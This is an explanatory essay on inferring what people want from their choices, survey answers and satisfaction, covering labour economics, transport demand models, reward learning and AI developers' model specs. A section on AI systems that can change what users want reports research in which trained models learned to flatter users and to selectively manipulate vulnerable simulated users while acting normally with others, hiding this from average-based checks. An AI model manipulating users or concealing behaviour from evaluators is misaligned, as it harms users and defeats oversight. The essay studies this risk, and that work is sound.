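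People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own picks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. Training one model on everyone's picks reduced the difference to 5 points but produced more errors for every group. Some of the difference is inevitable, since people who contradict themselves are harder to predict. More tellingly, for three of the four training sessions tested, errors for the doubly unstable group rose significantly as people answered more questions after the training data ended.

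The explanations are similar to those for working hours. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired of the kidney questions. A developer should give more weight to their latest picks if they had worked it out, but the earlier picks are better if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which explanation applies to an individual from picks alone and also need people's reasons.

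Repeating a question within a session can at least separate random error from drift. Suppose a rater picks patient A nine times out of ten, at random. Two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If the rater picks A 90% of the time in the first session and only 70% in the last, answers from those two sessions will differ 34% of the time. More disagreement between sessions than within a session is a sign of drift, but it doesn't show the cause.

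These were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so the results are weak evidence of how professional raters change over a year. They never saw the outcomes of their choices, unlike the manufacturer's employees, who found out what a free Friday was like, so they could learn only about their own opinions.

### When the system can change the person

An AI system that deals with the same person repeatedly can change what that person wants, and training may reward the system for doing so.

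Suppose a system answers one question a week, and the user gives a thumbs-up to 80% of careful answers and 60% of flattering ones. After four weeks of flattery, the user gets used to it and approves of 95% of flattering answers. A system trained only to win approval for its next answer will be careful, because 80% is more than 60%. Over 20 weeks, careful answers get an average of 16 thumbs-up. Flattering answers get 2.4 in the first four weeks and 15.2 in the other sixteen, for a total of 17.6. Training that rewards total approval over ten weeks or more will therefore favor flattery.

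A system can change what a user wants without anyone intending it, and total approval does not show whether the system served the user's wants or changed them. A good teacher would also score well on total approval, because pupils who dislike hard exercises for a month then come to value them. So a ban on ever influencing users would exclude some of the most useful things an AI system could do.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when a person's preferences can change. Each one either allows influence the person would not want or makes the system too cautious. Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while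 behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss this. The experiment shows that training can produce such a strategy, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often the strategy would work on real people. It also did not track anyone's wants over months.

Employers also influence what workers want. A firm may lose fewer staff if they have stopped hoping for shorter hours. But employers earn money mostly from what workers produce, and a worker doesn't produce more by saying in a survey that they want to work 40 hours a week instead of 32. When an AI system is trained on its users' approval, training directly adjusts the system to increase that approval, which the system can affect by changing the users themselves. Training can also try far more variations than any personnel department.

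Ordinary RLHF gives a system less incentive to change what people want, because the reward model stays fixed while the system trains against it, so changing a rater's mind doesn't increase the reward. The risk grows when developers train on the reactions of returning users, particularly if they reward approval over many conversations. Counting return visits helps correct for quick reactions, such as those that favoured the flattering GPT-4o update, but it could make this problem worse.

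A developer could measure a new version's influence on users' preferences by keeping a random group on an older version for a few months while the rest use the new one, then asking both groups to rate the same prewritten responses. If users of the new version rated flattering answers higher than the others did, the new version caused the difference. To find out whether they had learned something or merely got used to flattery, the developer could show them cases in which a flattering answer had led someone into a bad decision, then ask them to rate the responses again.

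## How to combine choices and reports in one estimate

Job records and survey answers both contain errors. Collecting much more of whichever seems more reliable reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that people make every time. For choices, researchers have proved that even a complete record of what someone would do can't show what they want.

### Why more behaviour is not enough

A worker might keep her 40-hour job after her employer offers her 32 hours at the same hourly pay. She may want 40 hours, or she may want 32 but keep the schedule she is used to. Watching her refuse the same offer every year would not show which is true, because she would refuse it in either case.

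In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide every explanation of a person's behavior into two parts. The reward function specifies how much the person wants each outcome. The planner is the procedure, including any biases, by which the person turns those wants into actions. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

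Even an observer who knows what the worker would do in every possible situation can't rule out any reward function. For example, a reward function in which she wants only overtime predicts her behaviour perfectly if it is combined with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many theories, fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour is enough to generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, and the programs for three absurd explanations are almost that short.

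| What the worker wants | How she acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless |
| Whatever she does | Always picks what she wants most |
| The opposite of whatever she does | Always picks what she wants least |

A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd explanations. They point out that people disagree about what is irrational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgments.

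Opposite wants can also lead to the same action when people plan normally. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and believe, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable programming language can express the absurd explanations briefly, although someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. They see more promise in adding "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want or a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption, built into the conditional logit, is that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This rules out the worker who always picks what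 she wants least. But the model treats all mistakes as random, so a habit that makes a worker refuse shorter hours every year would look like a preference. Other researchers assume a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with what people want.

Evidence about how someone decides can also help us infer what they want. If we could see whether Alice was working out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know what she wanted. Similarly, if a worker never read the offer of 32 hours, we learn little from the fact that they didn't take it.

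Survey answers alone don't solve the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. If the worker says she wants 32 hours, a theorist can always explain her answer by adding a planner that makes her say things she doesn't mean. Her answer becomes useful once the researcher assumes that people with no reason to mislead usually name a number near the one they want. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and most of us rely on it every day.

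### Separating the jobs people want from the jobs on offer

Labour economists face a similar problem, but the factor they can't separate from preferences is usually the supply of jobs. In many countries, hours cluster at the full-time week, which may be because people like working 40 hours or because most jobs require it.

Dagsvik and Jia (2012), in *Labor supply as a discrete choice among latent jobs*, model workers as choosing among jobs instead of among hours. Each job has fixed pay and hours, plus features that the researcher can't see, such as the tasks and the location. If we leave out differences in wages, the chance that a worker has a job with h hours is

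P(h) = m(h) × exp(v(h)) / (sum of m(k) × exp(v(k)) over every number of hours k)

Here v(h) is the value of working h hours for the pay they bring, and m(h) is the number of h-hour jobs open to the worker. Common schedules attract more people because each extra job is another chance to find one with appealing tasks or a short commute. Economists call this a model of random utility and random opportunities. Capéau and Decoster (2016) use one in *Getting tired of work, or re-tiring in absence of decent job opportunities?* to study whether older Belgians work less because they enjoy it less or because they have fewer jobs to choose from.

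Suppose 20% of workers have a 30-hour job, 60% a 40-hour job and 20% a 50-hour job. At least three explanations fit these shares exactly. In the two middle columns, each set of three numbers gives relative values for 30, 40 and 50 hours.

| Explanation | exp(v) | Jobs available | Shares if all three schedules were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like 40 hours | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 20%, 60%, 20% |
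| Employers mostly offer 40 hours | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| People like 30 hours but seldom find such jobs | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 6, 2 | 50%, 25%, 25% |

Records of hours can be used to estimate only the product of exp(v) and the number of jobs. Many economists had fitted the cluster at full-time hours by adding a term for those hours to the utility function. Dagsvik and Jia point out that this term could equally represent the number of full-time jobs.

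The difference doesn't matter for some forecasts. A tax cut changes take-home pay, and if job offers stay the same, economists can predict its effect without knowing why people cluster at 40 hours. (Dagsvik and Jia's proof of this assumes that the mix of hours on offer is the same at every wage.) But a law that let everyone choose among the three schedules would change no one's hours in the first row, while in the third it would change the hours of more than half of the 40-hour workers.

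In *Labour Supply and Taxation with Restricted Choices*, Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2014) show that economists can work out workers' preferences if they know what jobs are on offer, or the offers if they know the preferences. If they know neither, they have to rely more heavily on assumed formulas. In *Hours Restrictions and Labor Supply*, Dickens and Lundberg also treat job offers as unknown, and estimate that workers were on average about ten hours a week away from the hours they wanted.

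Survey answers about desired hours can show which explanation is right. If half of these workers say they would choose 30 hours, a quarter say 40 and a quarter say 50, the third explanation is right. Dividing the share of workers who work each schedule by the share who want it gives 0.4, 2.4 and 0.8, so 40-hour jobs are six times as common as 30-hour jobs.

*Job Search, Hours Restrictions, and Desired Hours of Work* (Bloemen, 2008) applies this idea to a model of job search. Each job offer is a random draw of a wage and a number of hours, and people's answers about desired hours make it possible to separate what they want from what employers offer. Because the model doesn't assume that every accepted job has ideal hours, Bloemen could use Dutch data from the late 1980s to examine whether lower unemployment benefits push people into jobs with hours they don't want.

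This method passes any error in the answers on to the estimated job offers. Suppose 50 of every 100 workers want 30 hours, but ten of those 50 say 40 because they are used to it. The stated shares become 40%, 35% and 25%. The economist would conclude that 40-hour jobs are only 3.4 times as common as 30-hour jobs, and would underestimate how much employers restrict hours.

### Asking for a price at two levels of hours

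A recent Dutch study uses questions about pay instead of desired hours. Nearly half of retiring workers in the Netherlands go straight from full-time work to none. They may not want part-time work, or employers may pay too little per hour for it. In *Labor Supply vs. Demand of Older Workers*, Groneck, Maurer and Wallenius (2025) prove that in a simple model, no one can distinguish a dislike of work from a pay penalty for short hours, even with complete records of everyone's hours, earnings and other income.

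In May 2025 they therefore asked 2,371 people aged 45 to 75 for the lowest pay they would accept for a job like their own, and for the same job with different hours. Full-time workers considered 24 or 32 hours a week, and part-time workers considered 38. The answers describe preferences, because the lowest pay someone would accept does not depend on what employers offer. Given these preferences, the researchers can infer the pay penalty from actual earnings and hours.

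In the preliminary results, a typical 55-year-old man would need about 1.5% more pay per hour to go from 40 hours to 30, while a 65-year-old man would accept about 3% less. Women would accept 25% to 30% less. If these answers are accurate, most men who work full-time at 55 want to, but many women in full-time jobs do not.

The answers are open to doubt, though, because the typical woman's lowest acceptable wage was well above what her own job paid. Taken literally, her answer means she would turn down a job just like the one she had. Groneck and colleagues suggest that the hypothetical job seemed less flexible than a real one because its other features stayed fixed until retirement. If this raised every answer by the same amount, it wouldn't affect the estimated value of shorter hours, because that is the difference between two answers. But it would still make women seem to dislike work in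 general more than they do.

### One likelihood for choices and answers

Transport planners often have to forecast demand for services that barely exist, so they have long combined records of trips with surveys. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, assume that people trade off time and money in the same way when they travel and when they answer questions. They let the two kinds of data differ in other respects. Applied to jobs, the chance that a worker takes job j is

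P(takes j) = exp(v_j + c_j) / (sum of exp(v_k + c_k) over every job k)

and the chance that the worker names job j in a survey is

P(names j) = exp(μ(v_j + b_j)) / (sum of exp(μ(v_k + b_k)) over every job k)

Both formulas contain v, the value the worker places on a job's pay and hours. The term c covers anything that affects only choices. This includes the number of available jobs, m, because multiplying exp(v) by m is the same as adding log m to v. The term b covers anything that affects only answers, such as a tendency to give answers close to one's current hours. The scale μ allows choices and answers to have different amounts of noise, and is below 1 if answers are noisier.

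The researcher then looks for the values of v, c, b and μ that make the joint log-likelihood as large as possible:

log L = (sum over choices of log P(takes the chosen job)) + (sum over answers of log P(names the stated job))

We can tell noise from a real difference in values by comparing the trade-offs in the two sources. Suppose that in the job records an extra euro adds 0.01 to the value of a job and an extra hour takes away 0.30, while in the survey the figures are 0.005 and 0.15. In both sources, it takes 30 euros to make up for an extra hour, so the values match and μ is 0.5. If the survey figures were 0.01 and 0.15, it would take only 15 euros, and no μ could make the sources match.

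Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese route where trains competed with buses and cars. Only four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages, and those carriages were always full, so ticket sales could not show how many more people wanted them. The researchers asked passengers to rank the train, the bus and the car under various conditions, such as having 13 high-grade trains a day.

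An hour of travel time was worth about 1,500 yen when estimated from actual business trips, about 400 yen from survey answers, and 560 yen from the joint model. None of these figures is precise, because the estimated effect of travel time was not statistically significant in any of the models. The joint figure is probably closer to the survey's partly because there were 434 usable answers and only 255 usable trips.

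The general appeal of the train relative to the car also differed significantly between the two sources, so the researchers estimated it separately for each and used the estimate from actual trips in their forecasts. They predicted that 13 high-grade trains a day would raise the railway's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. This increase rests entirely on what bus and car passengers said they would do. In the likelihood, the appeal of the new carriages appears only in the survey formula, as does any tendency to exaggerate, so the researchers had to decide that it was a real preference and belonged in the forecast.

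### Combining 32 hours and 38 hours

A worker says she wants to work 32 hours a week, and a model of her job moves suggests 38. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of the random error in each figure, are 6 and 8 hours. If neither figure is biased and the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error. That gives the answer a weight of 64% and the job moves 36%:

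0.64 × 32 + 0.36 × 38 ≈ 34.2

The combined standard error is 4.8 hours, smaller than either of the originals.

Now suppose the wording of the survey lowers people's answers by three hours. The corrected answer is 35, and the combined estimate rises to about 36.1. We can write both calculations as one log-likelihood, leaving out a constant:

log L = −(32 − b − d)² / (2 × 36) − (38 − d)² / (2 × 64)

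Here d is the hours she truly wants and b is the bias in her answer. The best estimate of d is 34.2 if b is 0 and 36.1 if b is −3. But we can't determine b from only her answer of 32 hours and the 38 hours implied by her job moves. Both figures fit perfectly if d is 38 and b is −6, but they fit just as well if she wants 32 hours and her job moves overstate this by six.

More data of the same kind makes the problem harder to notice. Averaging over 100 similar workers reduces the combined estimate's standard error from 4.8 hours to about 0.5. But if the researcher doesn't know about the three-hour bias, the estimate stays at 34.2 hours, now four standard errors below the correct 36.1.

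To estimate the survey's bias, the researcher needs people for whom a better measure exists. Suppose 100 workers answer the survey, and their employer then lets them choose any hours at the same hourly pay. If they choose, on average, three more hours than they said they wanted, the survey understates desired hours by about three. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of eight hours, the standard error of this correction is 0.8 hours. With four workers it would be 4 hours, so the researcher should lower the weight on the corrected answers from 64% to 55%, which would make the combined estimate 36.3 hours.

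The correction may not apply to everyone else. People at a firm that lets them choose their hours may have thought about those hours more carefully than most, so their answers may be more accurate. Comparing two versions of a question, as the German surveys allow, shows how much the answers differ but not which version is more accurate.

The errors may also be related. A worker with a dreadful boss may say she wants very short hours and then take a job with short hours to recover. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the standard error of the combined estimate from 4.8 hours to 5.8. Morikawa and colleagues note the same problem in their method. When the same person's choices and answers share unmeasured influences, the estimates still approach the right values as the sample grows, but the usual standard errors are wrong.

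### When pooling makes the estimate worse

*Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) uses simulated data to study how biases in choices and survey answers affect an estimate that combines them. Choices can mislead if people care about something the researcher hasn't measured. For example, stylish cars may cost more and still sell well, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Survey answers can mislead because respondents don't have to pay for what they pick.

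Researchers usually check whether they can combine two sources with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much worse the model fits when both sources have to share the same values. Helveston and colleagues show that this test can miss errors that have the same direction and size in both sources. This could easily happen with working hours. Long-hours jobs may have better prospects, which would make long hours look attractive in records of job moves, and people may report wanting hours close to the long hours they already work. Researchers might then get an estimate of 38 hours from both sources for someone who wants 32, and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

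Biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so a combined estimate may be right by luck. Helveston and colleagues also warn that survey data often contain more information than market data, because researchers design the questions to vary every feature. The combined estimate may then mostly reflect the survey. They reviewed 29 earlier studies that pooled the two kinds of data, and only one considered whether unmeasured features had biased the choices.

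### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives AI developers a similar way to combine feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from its own set of options, even if nobody showed the person a list. The developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option implies about the AI system's behaviour.

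| Feedback | Options | What the feedback implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pick between two responses | The two responses | The picked response is better |
| Written instruction | Other instructions the person could have given | Behaviour that fits this instruction is better, on average, than behaviour that fits the others |
| Reward or punishment, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Reward or punish | The behaviour was better or worse than the person expected |
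| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping is better than carrying on |

An AI system can learn more from an instruction by considering what other instructions the person could have given. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Likewise, an AI system should not respond to a request for short answers with a single word, because a user who wanted one-word answers could have asked for them.

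If the pieces of feedback are independent once we know what the person wants, their joint probability is a product of conditional logits:

P(all feedback) = product over i of [exp(β_i × r(option given)) / (sum of exp(β_i × r(option)) over the options in set i)]

Every factor contains the same reward function r, as choices and answers share v in the transport model. The coefficient β_i measures how reliably people give feedback of type i, so it corresponds to μ.

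Getting these coefficients wrong can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a user's reward is one point higher either for short answers or for long ones, and both are equally likely at first. The user asks for short answers but then picks the longer response twice. If β is 3 for instructions and 1 for picks, the odds are e³ to e², or about 2.7 to 1, that the user prefers short answers. If the developer sets β to 3 for picks as well, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of long answers. AI agents that receive both kinds of information have to judge how much weight to give each, and in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment two companies' agents weighted them differently.

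Jeon and colleagues' formula has no separate bias terms like b and c, so the developer has to account for bias when deciding what the options are and what they imply. Their treatment of reward and punishment illustrates this. A user who expects excellent answers may give a merely good one a thumbs-down, and a developer who took the click literally would conclude that the answer was bad. But users' expectations are hard to observe, and a wrong list of options leads to the errors that Freedman and colleagues found in their simulations.

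Unlike labour economists working with old records, developers can also choose which type of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that always requested the type it expected to learn most from. Demonstrations of good behaviour were the most useful at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### Training on several kinds of feedback

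In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They computed all the feedback from each environment's true reward, using expert agents trained on that reward.

| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour, based on its true reward |
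| Comparison | Which of two stretches had the higher true reward |
| Demonstration | A stretch of behaviour by an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert agent's better version of a given stretch |
| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Comparison of descriptions | Which of two such groups had the higher average |

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples of each type of feedback, then trained new agents to maximise the learned rewards. With error-free feedback, the agents matched the experts in three environments for some types of feedback. In other environments, including those with a swimming robot and a four-legged robot, they did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. Metz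 and colleagues also built a joint reward model from several feedback types, and they conclude that diverse feedback can produce strong reward models.

These results show that developers need not rely on pairwise comparisons alone. They are weaker evidence about how to combine feedback from people. All six types of feedback came from the same true reward, so the assumption that every source reflects the same values, which Helveston and colleagues found risky, was true by design. Descriptions may also have done well because they contained average rewards for whole groups of situations, which no human rater could supply accurately.

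Evidence from people is less encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, participants' own requests and stated priorities barely improved predictions of their preferences. A better method of combining these statements with choices might improve predictions more, but it can't recover information that the statements don't contain.

Developers could add bias terms to their reward models, as transport researchers do. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) extended the transport method to subjective ratings, so it could in principle cover scores for AI responses as well as picks. Suppose ordinary raters pick a flattering response over an equally accurate plain one 60% of the time, while reviewers with more time and a record of what the user did next pick it only 40% of the time. In log-odds, the unit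 of the Bradley-Terry score, these are 0.41 and −0.41. The developer could add the difference, 0.81, as a bias term for flattery when fitting the ordinary raters' picks, then leave it out of the reward used for training. A few thousand careful reviews could correct millions of quick picks, provided that ordinary raters overrate flattery by about the same amount in the picks that weren't reviewed.

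This correction assumes that the careful reviewers are right, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It also assumes that reviewers and raters want the same things. In the transport and labour studies, the same people usually make the choices and give the answers. But AI developers often collect picks from paid raters and instructions from users, and if the two groups have different values, a model that fits one reward function to both will describe neither accurately. A developer could check for this by having some users do the raters' task and comparing their picks with the raters'.

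## Whether choices, reports or satisfaction should count as values

When someone's choices and survey answers disagree, a researcher who combines them has to make an assumption about which is mistaken. The right assumption depends on whether the researcher wants to measure what people would pick, how satisfied they would be, or what they would stand by after careful thought. These can differ for the same person.

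Daniel, for example, works 48 hours a week and takes home 15 pounds an hour. He says in a survey that he would choose to work 38 hours, with his pay changing to match. His employer then offers him this, and he refuses because the 150 pounds a week he would lose pays for his daughter's college course. When he answered the survey, he was thinking of his own life rather than hers. He rates his satisfaction with his free time at two out of seven.

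### Choices and satisfaction in Britain

Akay and colleagues tested how often choices and satisfaction disagree. They estimated how single people in Britain trade income against free time, first from the hours these people worked and then from how satisfied they were. Interviewers had asked them to rate their satisfaction with their household income, their leisure time and their life overall from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the income and leisure ratings into one score, weighting each by how strongly life satisfaction rose with it. They then estimated how the score changed with income and hours worked, allowing for health, education, personality and other differences between people.

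Suppose an extra 100 pounds a week raises the score by 0.10 points and ten extra hours of work lower it by 0.20. It would take 200 pounds to make up for the ten hours, or 20 pounds an hour. Daniel earns 15 pounds an hour, so he would be more satisfied if he worked less. But his refusal of the 38-hour week implies that he values those ten hours of free time at less than 15 pounds an hour.

*Back to Bentham, Should We?* (Akay, Bargain and Jara, 2017) finds that the two methods give similar trade-offs on average. In about 60% of cases, people worked within ten hours of the week that would have given them the highest satisfaction score. The margin is generous, since someone who works 40 hours but would be most satisfied with 31 counts as a match. The researchers used it because their model of choices allowed only steps of ten hours. The other 40% were split about evenly between people who worked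 more than the hours that would have satisfied them most and people who worked less.

| Group | Share of the sample | More than ten hours from their most satisfying week | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 with children, no higher education | 16% | 64% | Too few hours |
| Women over 40, no higher education | 25% | 45% | Evenly split |
| Men over 40, no higher education | 18% | 43% | Too many hours |
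| Everyone | 100% | 40% | Evenly split |

The first three groups account for about three-quarters of the large differences. Akay and colleagues attribute these differences to the labour market. Less-educated workers may find few jobs with flexible hours, and single mothers may be unable to afford childcare. They argue that there is no reason to expect these groups to be less rational than others or to have more unusual goals.

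That argument is plausible for the older men but weaker for the mothers, some of whom may want to be at home with a small child even if they are less satisfied there. *Experienced versus decision utility* (Jara, 2023), the published version of the companion study, used proxies for constraints and found that they could explain more than half of the deviations. It also reports a higher share of people whose choices are consistent with maximising their satisfaction, about three-quarters.

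The choice of measure affects who appears to need help. Akay and colleagues ranked people by the hourly wage that would leave them as well off as they were if they had no other income. A mother who stays at home because she dislikes work would need a high wage to be as well off with a job, so she ranks as well off. A mother who wants a job but can't pay for childcare would need only a low wage, so she ranks as poor. An economist who assumes both chose freely will conclude that both dislike work.

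The ranks based on choices and on satisfaction had a correlation of 0.69. In the bottom fifth, 5% of people had a child under three when the ranking used choices, and 26% did when it used satisfaction. When people were instead ranked by the unearned income that would leave them equally well off if work paid nothing, the correlation was 0.86. For someone without a job, this measure doesn't depend on how much they dislike work.

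We can't tell from these results whether Daniel is making a mistake. Akay and colleagues acknowledge that people may work "too much" because they feel obliged to bring money home, and that they can't distinguish this from a constraint with their data. The score includes a person's satisfaction with the household's income, but not what the money does for anyone else in the household. The researchers also left out couples, because including them would have meant modeling how partners decide together.

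### Choosing against expected happiness

Daniel might know he would be happier with the shorter week and refuse it anyway. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested how common this is in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They described pairs of options to 2,699 Americans and asked most of them both which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. In one scenario, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and allowed about six.

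The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, but the mismatches were systematic. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, for example, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the better-paid job, and only 1% did the reverse.

The largest mismatch came when students at Cornell University chose between following their interests and a more practical career. Of those who expected the two to differ in happiness, 35% thought following their interests would make them happier but said they would choose the practical career. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers, so carelessness can't explain much of the 35%.

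Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. A person's own expected happiness was the best single predictor of their choice, but a sense of purpose, control over their life, their family's happiness and social status also helped to predict it. A parent who cares about his family's happiness, as Daniel does, can choose an option that he expects will make him less happy without making a mistake.

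These were hypothetical choices and predicted feelings, and the gap between real choices and real feelings may be larger or smaller. Akay and colleagues cite a survey by Fleurbaey and Schwandt in which about 60% of people couldn't think of an easy way to raise their satisfaction. This gives a similar impression of how often people have what they think would satisfy them.

### When choices count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Bernheim and Rangel judge what is good for someone by what that person chooses. In their framework, one option is better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If Daniel picks 48 hours when that box is already ticked on his employer's form, but 38 when the other box is ticked, the framework doesn't rank the two.

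An economist may set a choice aside only with specific evidence that the person misunderstood or overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. An economist can't discard Daniel's refusal of the shorter week just because he looks tired, but would have good reason to discard it if Daniel wrongly believed he would lose his pension by accepting.

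This rule protects people from observers who mistake their own tastes for other people's errors. But it may leave many options unranked if people's choices often depend on how the options are presented. It also works badly when the act of choosing changes how someone feels. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a woman called Norma splits some money equally because she feels responsible for the outcome, though she would prefer that someone else gave her all of it. She won't hand over the decision either, because she would still feel responsible. Daniel might be relieved if his employer moved everyone to 38 hours, but feel that he had let his daughter down if he asked for the change himself. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes using reports of well-being to describe the states of mind that each option produces, and choices to find out which states people prefer.

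Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), are more willing to doubt choices. They list five circumstances in which a choice is more likely to differ from what serves the person's real interests:

- The person accepted a default instead of actively choosing.
- The decision was complex.
- The person had little experience of the options.
- Somebody was marketing one of them.
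- The costs and benefits came at different times.

Daniel actively refused the offer, and nobody was marketing long hours to him. But he has never tried a 38-hour week, and he would have to compare free time now with his daughter's prospects years later. On this view his refusal is decent evidence, and a three-month trial of the shorter week would improve it. A rater's choice between two long medical answers is weaker evidence, because the decision is complex and the rater never experiences the results.

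### When satisfaction or considered judgment counts

Every choice depends on a forecast, and people can forecast badly. This is the best argument for using satisfaction, because people report on a life they are already living. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors revived this idea in 1997 under the name "experienced utility", to distinguish it from the "decision utility" that economists infer from choices. Satisfaction can also show when people are unhappy in a situation they didn't choose. Without satisfaction data, the British mothers who couldn't find suitable work would have looked like people who didn't want any.

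The usual objection to using satisfaction is that people get used to their circumstances. Akay and colleagues note that resilient poor people may report high satisfaction and demanding rich people low satisfaction, which doesn't justify taking money from the first group to give to the second. They partly avoid this problem by comparing how satisfaction changes with income and hours instead of comparing overall levels. But if people adapt to long hours more easily than to a low income, the estimated trade-off between income and hours will still be wrong.

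The satisfaction view supports a shorter week for Daniel, even if he said that his daughter's education mattered more to him than how he felt. Many people would consider that a reason to reject the view. The employer can still learn from his low score that the long hours are hard on him and that it may be worth looking for other ways to help.

Daniel's reasons carry more weight if his considered judgments count as his values. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. By this standard, if Daniel talked the decision through after a good night's sleep and still preferred 48 hours, that would be his true preference, whatever he had told the survey. Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents a simple question that comes close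 to this standard: which option would they *want* themselves to choose?

This view explains why some choices are mistakes without treating every sacrifice as one. But nobody can observe what Daniel would think with full information and perfect reasoning. An adviser who claims to know may be describing what the adviser would do, so helping Daniel think is safer than predicting his conclusion.

### Norms instead of preferences

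*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Daniel's ranking of 48 hours above 38 looks the same whether he is devoted to his daughter or afraid of his boss. Using a reward model that gives every response a single score also assumes that all values can be placed on one scale, and some may not fit.

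They propose that developers should instead align an AI system with norms that suit its role, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those norms. A good financial adviser would tell Daniel how much of his lost pay he would recover through lower taxes, disclose any commission and avoid pressuring him. These duties are the same whichever working week he prefers. A system that sets shifts for his whole workplace would need different norms, because his colleagues have to cover any hours he gives up.

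On this view, raters who follow a sound guideline instead of their own taste are doing their job. But a developer still has to decide who writes the norms and what to do if the people affected disagree. The system would also still have to learn what people want, since one of an adviser's main duties is to serve the client's goals. In Daniel's case, it would have to work out whether his goal was a shorter week or his daughter's course.

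### What developers have decided

AI companies have begun to publish their own answers. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains why models should follow instructions rather than OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the changes OpenAI made to the Spec in October. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

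The word "ordinarily" allows for other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. The model can therefore still use past behaviour to interpret instructions.

OpenAI also tells models to consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. Its example, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This is close to the considered-judgment view, except that the user has to do the considering.

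Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes what a person is asking for right now from the deeper goal behind the request. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It treats depending on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

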